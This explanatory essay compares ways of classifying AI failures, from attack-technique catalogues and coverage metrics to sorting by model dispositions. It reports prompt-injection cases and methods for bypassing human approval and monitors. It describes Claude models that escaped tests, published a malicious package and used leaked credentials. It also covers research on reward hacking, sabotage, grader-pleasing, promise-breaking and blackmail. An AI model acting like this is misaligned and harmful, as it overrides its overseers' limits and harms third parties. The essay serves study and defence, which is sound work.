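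An early case only partly supports the reply. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. The most successful role play against GPT-4 worked for 75 per cent of requests on that model and none on Claude, but Base64 still worked on Claude. We would expect this if role play and Base64 have different causes. However, instructions to answer in an unusual style, which Wei and colleagues also attribute to competing objectives, still worked on Claude for 25 per cent of requests. Claude also refused a harmless request when it came inside one of the role plays. The training seems to have taught the model to avoid a format without changing how it weighed competing objectives.

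### When the whole system fails

All of these causes are inside the model. An agent also has a memory, tools, permissions and perhaps a person who approves its actions, and any of these can fail. In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team published a catalogue of such failures, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues. It lists 27 failure modes and, separately, eight effects they can have, such as denial of service or harm to the user.

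Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes a list that a company team compiled from its tests of Microsoft's own agents, reviews by other groups at the company and interviews with outside developers. The list separates security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures that are new with agents, such as one agent impersonating another, from those already seen in other AI systems but more serious in agents, such as hallucination.

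Separating failures from effects avoids some of the confusion in the OWASP lists. In Microsoft's main example, an attacker emails an AI assistant that manages someone's inbox. The assistant stores the attacker's instructions in its memory and later acts on them, which lets the attacker extract data. The failure is memory poisoning, and the effect is the misuse of the assistant's powers. Microsoft's suggested fixes include requiring outside validation of every memory change and restricting which parts of the system can read the memory.

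The separation is incomplete because several of the failure modes are attacks. "Agent injection" describes what an attacker does, while "insufficient isolation" and "incorrect permissions" describe flaws in the system. An injection that succeeds because of incorrect permissions therefore belongs under both "agent injection" and "incorrect permissions".

Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026 after a year of testing deployed agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes, including false claims of authority between agents, instructions hidden in the on-screen content an agent processes, and agents that reveal how they work. Microsoft attributes the additions largely to new kinds of product, such as agents that operate a computer's screen. The list therefore depends more on what developers build than on how attackers write, even though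 gaining seven entries in a year may make it seem no more stable than a list of techniques.

The testers bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. Some wore people down with repeated requests for consent. Others split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft now recommends breaking a compound action into its parts before asking for approval, and describing it from the actual tool calls instead of the agent's own account. These fixes are specific to the failure, which counts in the taxonomy's favour. The announcement gives no counts, only descriptions such as "very high", so it is harder to judge how often each failure occurred.

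### What can a misled agent do?

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", goes further and leaves the attacker's method out altogether. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent is dangerous when it combines three things:

1. access to private data;
2. exposure to content that an attacker could control;
3. a way to send data out.

An attacker can then put instructions in the content, and the agent may collect the data and send it to the attacker. Willison considers a filter that catches 95 per cent of such instructions a failure by web security standards, because attackers will keep trying until one gets through. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, however the attacker words the instructions.

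GitHub's official connector for agents met all three conditions by itself. It let an agent read public comments that anyone could write, read private code, and publish changes that others could see. Companies have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave. In June 2026 OpenAI began to offer this fix as a setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that ChatGPT can make (Willison, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). OpenAI does not claim that the setting keeps injected instructions from reaching the model.

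On this view, the useful way to divide failures is by what a misled system can do. Suppose a company has two agents that read customers' emails. One can only write summaries for staff, and the other can also search the accounts and send replies. The same hidden instruction might fool both, but the first would write a false summary and the second would leak customer records, so the company should treat them as different risks. Two analysts should also agree fairly easily on the classification, because they can read most of it from each agent's configuration.

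Deciding whether an agent is able to send data out can be difficult, though. Anthropic had allowed Claude's web tool to open only addresses that came from the user, from search results or from pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher used this last permission to extract a user's name, home city and employer, by building a site where the links Claude chose to open revealed the information. Anthropic fixed this by removing the permission. Earlier that year, researchers found that an agent in another Anthropic product could upload files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own site, which the product had to allow while blocking unapproved sites.

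The rule also covers only data theft. An agent that reads untrusted content and can delete files may do serious damage without access to private data or a way to send it out. A company that sorts its agents by consequence needs a similar rule for each consequence it cares about, and may need more rules as agents gain new powers.

If models stopped obeying injected instructions, these limits would matter less. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test of Claude Code, its programming agent, in a mode where an automatic check replaces most human approvals. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent models. An outside company ran the test, with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The result is impressive, but even if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.4 per cent would produce no successes about one time in eighteen. Willison wants more independent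 confirmation and doubts that any automatic check of this kind could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that looked like a normal part of its work.

In a separate study, Anthropic slipped a clearly dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6 per cent of them refused it. The automatic check would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands. That is far better than the testers did, which fits Microsoft's finding about human approval, but a company would still want to limit the damage from the 11 per cent that the check would have missed.

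### Harm without tools

Sorting by consequence, like cataloguing techniques, is little help with a chatbot that has no tools. All three disguises in the earlier example have the same consequence, so they go in one class. The only repair we can infer from that class is to check the answer before the user sees it. Willison considers jailbreaking a different issue from prompt injection, and Bryan and colleagues leave out failures that an agent inherits from its model unless the agent makes them worse. For these failures, developers still need an account of what went wrong in training.

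Limits on tools also do little when the person misusing an agent is its authorised user. Someone who asks a programming agent to write malware is not misleading it about whose instructions to follow, and the agent needs to be able to write code to do its job. Harmful actions can also happen without an attacker. An agent that tends to finish its task by whatever means are available might delete records in its way. If it loses permission to delete them, the same tendency could lead it to misuse any other tool it has.

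## The case for sorting by a model's dispositions

An agent that tends to finish its task by whatever means are available has a disposition. Philosophers' usual example is a fragile glass. Someone who calls a glass fragile claims that a knock would chip, crack or shatter it, and the claim covers knocks it has not yet received. A glass can be fragile for years without breaking, so a lack of past damage doesn't show that it is sturdy.

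Saying that a model has a disposition also means specifying what triggers it and which behaviors it produces, and predicting what the model will do in cases nobody has seen. For the agent, the trigger might be a task that it cannot finish by permitted means, and the behaviors might include deleting records, borrowing a colleague's password and faking a test result. The prediction is that the agent will do something similar when it faces a new obstacle and has a new tool. If the agent deletes records but never borrows passwords or fakes results, the prediction fails. Its problem is then limited to deletion, and its developers should fix that instead.

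People who favour sorting by dispositions think that failures that look different share the same dispositions. They regard an attacker's technique as one trigger among many, and some triggers involve no attacker.

### Failures with no attacker

When an agent causes harm while doing the job its owner gave it, there is no attacker for a catalogue of attacker techniques to describe. An analyst can still apply the catalogue by treating the agent as the intruder, as Google DeepMind has done. This works well for detection because using a stolen password leaves similar traces whether a person or an agent does it.

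Sorting by technique works less well for repair. Defenders can't change what a human intruder wants, so they reasonably concentrate on methods. But developers trained the agent and can train it differently. To do that, they need to know what kind of situation sets off the behaviour and what else the agent might do in that situation, and a list of techniques includes neither.

### Four break-ins, described twice

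In the summer of 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published that September, covers four incidents, all from exercises where a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a secret. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

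The most serious one involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package, and that nobody had registered its name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account, then published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that check new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to open the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

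The intruder used credentials it had found to get out of the test environment, created accounts, compromised a software supply chain, collected more credentials and used them to reach private data. An intrusion analyst would recognise every step, and two analysts would probably agree on this description. The description also suggests repairs, such as closing the route to the internet, watching for new accounts and keeping valuable credentials away from package scanners.

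Anthropic describes the same events with two dispositions. *Biased reasoning* is a tendency to interpret evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. *Recklessness* is a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. At one point Mythos 5 noted that PyPI's sign-up page seemed to belong to the real internet. One action later it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

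| Model | What an intrusion analyst might record | How the model described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package; used leaked credentials to open a database | Part of a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned nearby addresses; used passwords and access tokens to enter a third party's system | Part of a replica of the internet, set up for other competitors |
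| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a web application; downloaded and deleted user records | A real company, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Used a password from a file to gain administrator access; collected more credentials | Part of the exercise |

The techniques vary from row to row, but each model found a reason to treat its target as legitimate. An analyst who had only the middle column might not see why these incidents should be grouped together.

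The two descriptions also lead to different repairs, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both kinds. For security, the company moved its riskiest tests into stronger isolation and added a live monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the test and alerts a person. The training repairs concern reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic has been removing training tasks that a model can pass by cheating and adding impossible tasks where the model scores well only if it stops.

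Some of Anthropic's new rules for testers remove the trigger for a failure instead of changing the model. Testers should confirm in advance that an exercise has a solution, and they should tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. These fixes would be hard to think of from a list of techniques.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation isn't always an option, so a model's dispositions still matter. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. Biased reasoning can also weaken other defences. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the investigators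 removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

### Changing what the model sees

To find out what drove the behaviour, Anthropic edited what the models had just seen and restarted them partway through the incidents. A claim about a disposition implies that some edits will change the behaviour and others will not.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it continued to act outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of reruns. A line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

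The investigators also showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. These copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems, while the model had clearly said so for about 1 per cent during the incident. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but something about its history in the task changed how it did so. This is the best support for calling the reasoning biased rather than merely mistaken.

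Claude Opus 4.7 and the internal research model responded to different edits. Claude Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of unedited reruns, and in 67 per cent when the investigators added a record showing that the business was years old. A banner forbidding access reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. When its instructions let it give up the task without penalty, the internal research model did so every time, within four turns of finding its target offline.

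"Recklessness" therefore covers at least three patterns. Mythos 5 carried on despite strong hints that its target was real, Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real but assumed it had permission, and the research model carried on partly because it had no way to stop. A developer needs to know which pattern applies, because a clearer statement of permission would do little to help a model that is looking for a way to stop.

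These reruns began with the model's earlier misconduct in view, which may have encouraged more of it. Anthropic therefore also built a simulated exercise from scratch that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the later Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures don't estimate how often the models would do this in real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke them and they took such actions only after writing, correctly, that some or all of what they saw was fake.

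Anthropic also measured how often the models tried to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during ordinary programming work. If one disposition caused both results, models that did badly on one test should tend to do badly on the other.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempted escape during programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
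| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did badly on both, but the rank correlation between the two columns, which would be 1 if they put the models in the same order, is zero. In these figures, a model's behavior in the exercise does not predict its behavior in programming work. However, eight models are too few to establish whether the two are related, and Anthropic warns that the exact order depends on details of the automated tester.

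Anthropic also looked through Mythos 5's training and found no single root cause. Mild biased reasoning appeared in 3.4 per cent of attempts early in reinforcement learning and 2.0 per cent late, so training did not seem to be rewarding it.

Anthropic can't explain the bias, but it found that more training on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits reduced it. It compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that started from the same half-trained model and practised on more of these tasks. On a scale where 10 is the most biased, the median score was 6 for the half-trained model, 4 for the released model and 2 for the other version. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because staff found the alternative more usable, and now considers this a mistake.

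### One change in training, many kinds of misbehaviour

Better evidence that dispositions are real comes from experiments in which researchers change one thing in training and look for effects elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

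The same work also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The answers contained the same flaws, but this model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone was not responsible. A scheme that sorts failures by what a model visibly did in training would put the two models together, even though they behaved differently elsewhere.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what had changed inside such models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. One part, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced them. Further training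 on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

Training a model on insecure code is artificial, but developers can reward bad behaviour by accident. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. In November 2025 MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about such cheats and trained it on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 per cent of the time.

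Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in chat-like conversations, but it remained misaligned in agent tasks. More surprisingly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its misalignment elsewhere by 75 to 90 per cent, even though it still cheated almost every time.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2026, training a model on 80 of its own tasks that models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The September assessment includes a simplified simulation of an earlier attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

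An analyst would put sabotage, reward tampering and bioweapons advice in three different categories. Sorting by disposition groups them, and here the common cause is known because the experimenters introduced it. A model that does one of these things won't necessarily do the others, since it could acquire any of them separately.

### Models that try to please the grader

These results may occur because models learn to pursue whatever earns a high score. This is hard to check, because as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please its grader will behave the same as one that aims to do what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart, and defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

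Their method is to change that belief and see what follows. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and company leaders who prefer single ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The choice makes no difference to whether the code works, so if each copy follows its grader, pleasing the grader is the likeliest reason. They measured the effect as

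*gap = logit(rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − logit(rate when the leaders do)*

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). This scale keeps differences visible when a rate is already close to 0 or 100 per cent. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the company's leaders. In most tests, it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They think this model had learned to please its intended party less well than the others had.

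They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, grew from early to late in the run. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and leaders, changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anything it read about people's preferences.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a more serious behaviour, breaking a promise. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent after reading that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. On the logit scale, the gap between the two conditions grew from about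 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

Models that had learned to cheat were also more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, supplied two models trained on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. When choosing between two ways of writing a list, one model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so these models had apparently learned something more general than specific ways to cheat.

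The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Perhaps Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warned that a negative result on a new model might only reflect a poor set-up. For now, it would be a mistake to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

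### Why such tendencies spread

Nobody at OpenAI set out to reward an interest in graders. Researchers have begun to explain how a tendency can spread anyway, using ideas from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into two parts:

*change in average = selection + transmission*

Selection is the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. Transmission covers changes in the trait itself, such as when training alters how the model internally represents the same answer.

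Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10 per cent of its attempts, and that these attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time while the rest succeed 50 per cent of the time. If training favours attempts in proportion to their success, the share that involve the grader rises to 0.06 / 0.51, or about 12 per cent, after one round. If the advantage lasts, the share is about 41 per cent after ten rounds. The reasoning spreads because attempts that include it succeed more often, even if the grader never detects it.

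To test the equation, the researchers trained a model on school mathematics for 20 steps and tracked 15 features of its internal activity that the reward ignored. They froze the part of the model that produced those features, which removed transmission, and the equation accurately accounted for how the features changed. This shows that the calculation works on a real language model, though tracking internal features for 20 steps is far from predicting sabotage.

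In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One such pressure may be the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a hundred kinds of task each reward a different trick, training reinforces each trick on only one kind of task, but it may reinforce reasoning about the grader on all of them. In this model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start.

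If this is right, developers face an awkward choice, because they usually vary the training tasks to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks. The claim also makes the dispositional view testable, because researchers could train one copy of a model on a few kinds of task and another on many, with equal computing power, and compare how far each copy sides with its grader.

### Is a disposition more than a name?

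Critics can object that calling a model reckless only relabels its behavior, like the would-be doctor in a Molière play who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". If the only evidence that Mythos 5 is reckless is that it attacked a real company, then its recklessness cannot explain the attack.

The experiments answer this objection better for some dispositions than for others. The evidence is strongest for the toxic persona, because researchers found something inside the model and changed many kinds of answer by adjusting it. The evidence for reward-seeking is also good, since Højmark and colleagues altered one belief and the behaviour changed with it. Further evidence comes from the models that learned to cheat with and without permission. They cheated about equally often but behaved differently elsewhere, so a label that merely renamed the cheating could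 not have distinguished them.

The comparison between fresh copies of Mythos 5 and the one in the incident gives some support for biased reasoning as a disposition, as does the extra training that reduced it. Recklessness has the least support, because different cues affect it in different models and scores on one test of it do not predict scores on another. For now, recklessness is closer to a description of several incidents than an explanation of them.

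Investigators must also infer a model's dispositions, and they can infer them wrongly. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. Its tools for reading a model's internal activity found signs that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had called it simulated. But these tools can produce false findings, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the models believed, which suggests that analysts at different companies would not always assign the same disposition to the same incident.

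Models that behave alike may also have different dispositions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally. One model might want a high score for its own sake, and another because the score protects it from further changes. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seekers. The two would behave alike while a grader is present, but the second might stop trying to please graders that could no longer affect it. The method can separate loyalty to the grader from loyalty to users because someone thought to compare them, but it can't detect a loyalty that nobody has thought to test.

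Removing the obvious cause of a disposition also doesn't always remove the disposition. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini picks up from example answers written by another model, including a willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Deleting a small set of examples did not remove the blackmail trait, but having a different model answer the same prompts did. The trait apparently came from something in how the answers were written, which the researchers could not yet identify.

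Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suspects that the words researchers now use for model behaviour are holding the science back, and suggests terms that correspond more closely to how training works. Betley uses "cognitive pattern" to mean a computation inside the model that influences what it does in certain contexts and that training can strengthen or weaken. The word "recklessness" comes from the way people judge one another, and it might cover several of these patterns. Some of them might also produce behaviour that developers want, such as persisting with a difficult problem.

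## Does covering more techniques make a system safer?

A company that has to buy a defence this month cannot wait for researchers to agree on what recklessness is. It will probably take a list of attack techniques and count how many of them each product handles. That count is the product's coverage:

*coverage = classes that a defence detects (or a benchmark tests) ÷ all classes in the taxonomy*

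Under this formula a class is either covered or not, and every class counts the same. Attackers respect neither simplification.

### The average and the weakest class

Suppose a chatbot's filter faces ten classes of attack. It stops 95 per cent of attempts in nine of them and 20 per cent in the tenth. If its maker counts a class as covered whenever the filter stops any attempts in it, coverage is 100 per cent. The average share of attempts stopped is (9 × 95 + 20) / 10, or 87.5 per cent. But an attacker who knows about the tenth class will use only that class and succeed 80 per cent of the time.

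The average would be the right figure only if attackers spread their attempts evenly. More generally,

*attacker's success rate = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀*

where each *s* is the success rate in one class and each *w* is the share of attempts that the attacker puts there. The defender can lower the *s* values, but the attacker picks the *w* values. This changes which repairs are worth making. If the maker improves the nine good classes from 95 to 99 per cent, the average rises to 91.1 per cent and the attacker still succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If it improves the tenth class from 20 to 60 per cent instead, the average rises by almost the same amount, to 91.5 per cent, and the attacker's success rate halves.

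Keeping the weak class secret doesn't help much. If attempts are independent, an attacker who doesn't know which class is weak and tries each class once has about an 87 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95⁹ × 0.2).

Repeated attempts also make an attacker more likely to succeed against the strong classes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a strong prompt injection beat that model 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. They were most likely lower because some targets fail quickly while others resist almost everything, so an attacker who has failed fifty times has probably picked a hard one.

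An average can also hide differences between the settings in which people use a model. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time by the 200th attempt. The average of the two rates, about 39 per cent, is far from the rate in either setting.

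Wide coverage helps more when an attack needs several steps. An intruder on a company network may have to get in, steal a password, move to another machine, find the data and send it out. If the defender has an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing each step, the intruder completes all five unnoticed only about 3 per cent of the time. Even mediocre detection across many techniques is valuable in this case, because one alarm may be enough. Someone who wants a chatbot to give a forbidden answer needs only one step to work, so the case for coverage is weaker for jailbreaks than for network security, where the practice of measuring it began.

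### What security products actually cover

Even in conventional computer security, the evidence is discouraging. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as of October 2022. These products monitor company computers and raise an alarm when activity matches a rule. Analysts at each vendor tag the rules with ATT&CK techniques, and buyers can count the tags.

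The three products covered between 48 and 55 per cent of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. The vendors themselves rated many of the rules behind those figures as unimportant. When the researchers counted only the rules rated high-risk or worse, coverage fell to 25 per cent for Splunk and 26 per cent for Elastic. Carbon Black publishes no risk scores, but it does rate severity, and on that measure its coverage fell only from 55 to 46 per cent.

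No product had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these to find out why, and could suggest a reason for all but two:

- For 21 techniques, the known ways of detecting them work badly, often because they would raise too many false alarms.
- Thirteen target infrastructure other than the computers that these products watch.
- Eight take place on somebody else's systems, such as an attacker reading about the victim on social media.

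Some techniques had more than one such problem. A vendor could still write rules for many of them and mark them as covered, but the rules would give analysts more false alarms to work through, so covering more techniques could make a product worse.

The tags were also inconsistent. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that at least two products named in their rules. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique tag, and the tags matched perfectly for only one. Some of this is legitimate, since a hacking group does many things and two vendors may watch for different ones. But the researchers also found nearly identical rules with different tags. Elastic and Splunk both watched for certain uses of nslookup, a Windows program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic tagged its rule as a sign that an attacker was controlling the machine, while Splunk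 tagged its rule as a sign that an attacker was sending data out, so nearly the same rule counted as coverage of a different technique in each product.

A MITRE staff member told the researchers that varied labels might even be a good thing. Experienced analysts who use a label to understand an alarm can probably cope with the variation, but it is a problem for buyers who compare totals. A company that assesses cyber risk said its customers often read 90 per cent coverage as "90% secure".

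Virkud and colleagues show that two products with the same coverage figure may detect quite different things. They avoided ranking the products and did not measure how many intrusions each one stopped, so their results do not rule out that companies with higher coverage suffer fewer breaches.

### Counting the ways to carry out a technique

In September 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with companies such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike, proposed a replacement for the usual coverage chart. The usual chart is a heatmap of ATT&CK techniques, with covered ones in green and uncovered ones in red. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) points out that two organisations can both show a technique in green but differ greatly in how well they can detect it.

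The Center's first measure is *implementation coverage*. An implementation is a distinct way of carrying out a technique, ignoring incidental details such as file names. For example, an intruder can make Windows run a program at a set time by using its scripting language, running a command-line tool or editing the registry directly. Each leaves different traces. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules can detect two, the team reports 2/8 instead of a green box.

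The second measure, *detection quality*, has two parts. Robustness is how hard it is for an intruder to avoid producing the signal that triggers a rule. Precision is how well that signal separates attacks from normal work. Increasing one can reduce the other. A rule that matches the name of a known malicious file rarely raises a false alarm, but the intruder can rename the file. It is harder to evade a rule that matches something every intruder must do, but employees may routinely do the same thing.

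The Center has released a calculator that automatically computes these scores from a team's rules, and has also tried the approach on 144 rules for Windows security logs. MITRE's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* concludes that ATT&CK tags alone do not show the depth or quality of coverage.

This is a clear improvement, because rules detect particular actions, not techniques in general. But 2/8 is still a count, and the intruder can choose any of the other six implementations. The denominator also includes only the implementations that somebody has written down. The Center built its catalogue from ATT&CK's examples and a public collection of tests called Atomic Red Team, using a language model to break them into steps. If someone discovers a ninth implementation, the score drops to 2/9 even though the team's defences haven't changed. Feffer presents no evidence yet on whether teams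 with better scores have fewer breaches.

An equivalent catalogue for chatbots would be much harder to complete, because attackers can word a prompt in far more ways than they can schedule a program.

### The most dangerous attacker looked ordinary

Judging safety by coverage also assumes that attackers who use more techniques are more dangerous. Anthropic could check this using data on accounts it had banned. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 actions by these accounts and matched each one to ATT&CK.

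The perfect fit is weaker support for the catalogue than it seems, because Anthropic had banned many more accounts and chose these 832 because it knew enough about them to map their techniques onto ATT&CK. Accounts whose behaviour was hard to describe in ATT&CK's terms may have been less likely to be included. The analysts also found that, although ATT&CK lists each action in an attack run by an AI agent, it has no entry for the agent's important role in linking the stages and deciding what to do next without a person.

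Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The correlation was 0.27, so technique counts account for only about 7 per cent of the variation in risk scores. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. A model can supply techniques that its user has never learned, so using many techniques no longer indicates much expertise.

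Anthropic devised the risk score itself. The score adds points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added these instead of multiplying them so that an account would still get a high score if, say, it had built working malware but had no known victim. They describe the result as a measure of how concerning a case is, not a prediction of whether an attack will succeed. The correlation of 0.27 is therefore between breadth and Anthropic's rating of concern, and a different formula might give a different figure. They also found that accounts using AI to move between machines inside a network scored about ten points above the average, but part of that difference may come from the scoring itself, which gives such techniques some of the highest weights.

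The attacker that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 is a persuasive example whatever one thinks of the score. It broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, using Claude Code for most of the work. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Ranking the 832 accounts by technique count would not have put this one at the top.

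Detecting individual techniques can still help against an attacker like GTG-1002, which had to log in to remote machines and collect data. A defender could have caught it at either step. But it could move between steps faster than a human team, which leaves less time to respond to an alarm, and a coverage figure doesn't measure speed.

### Does the list ever close?

If researchers eventually ran out of new attacks, a defender could hope to cover them all. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on this for language models. The team, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a language model to extract every named attack, except attacks on training, from 932 papers published since 2023. The model found 6,366 mentions.

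Many of the attacks were duplicates under different names. GCG, an algorithm that searches for meaningless strings that make a model comply, appeared under 29 names. Merging such duplicates left 2,521 distinct groups of attacks. Counting every mention would have made the field look more than twice as varied as it is.

Even so, papers kept introducing new attacks. The table shows how many attacks the papers mentioned and how many new ones they introduced. The per-paper figures are calculated from the published counts, and the table omits the first half of 2023, which has only three papers.

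| Period | Papers | Attacks mentioned per paper | New attacks per paper | New attacks as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 42 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 26.9% |
| Early 2024 | 74 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 19.1% |
| Late 2024 | 120 | 8.1 | 1.2 | 14.7% |
| Early 2025 | 183 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 16.8% |
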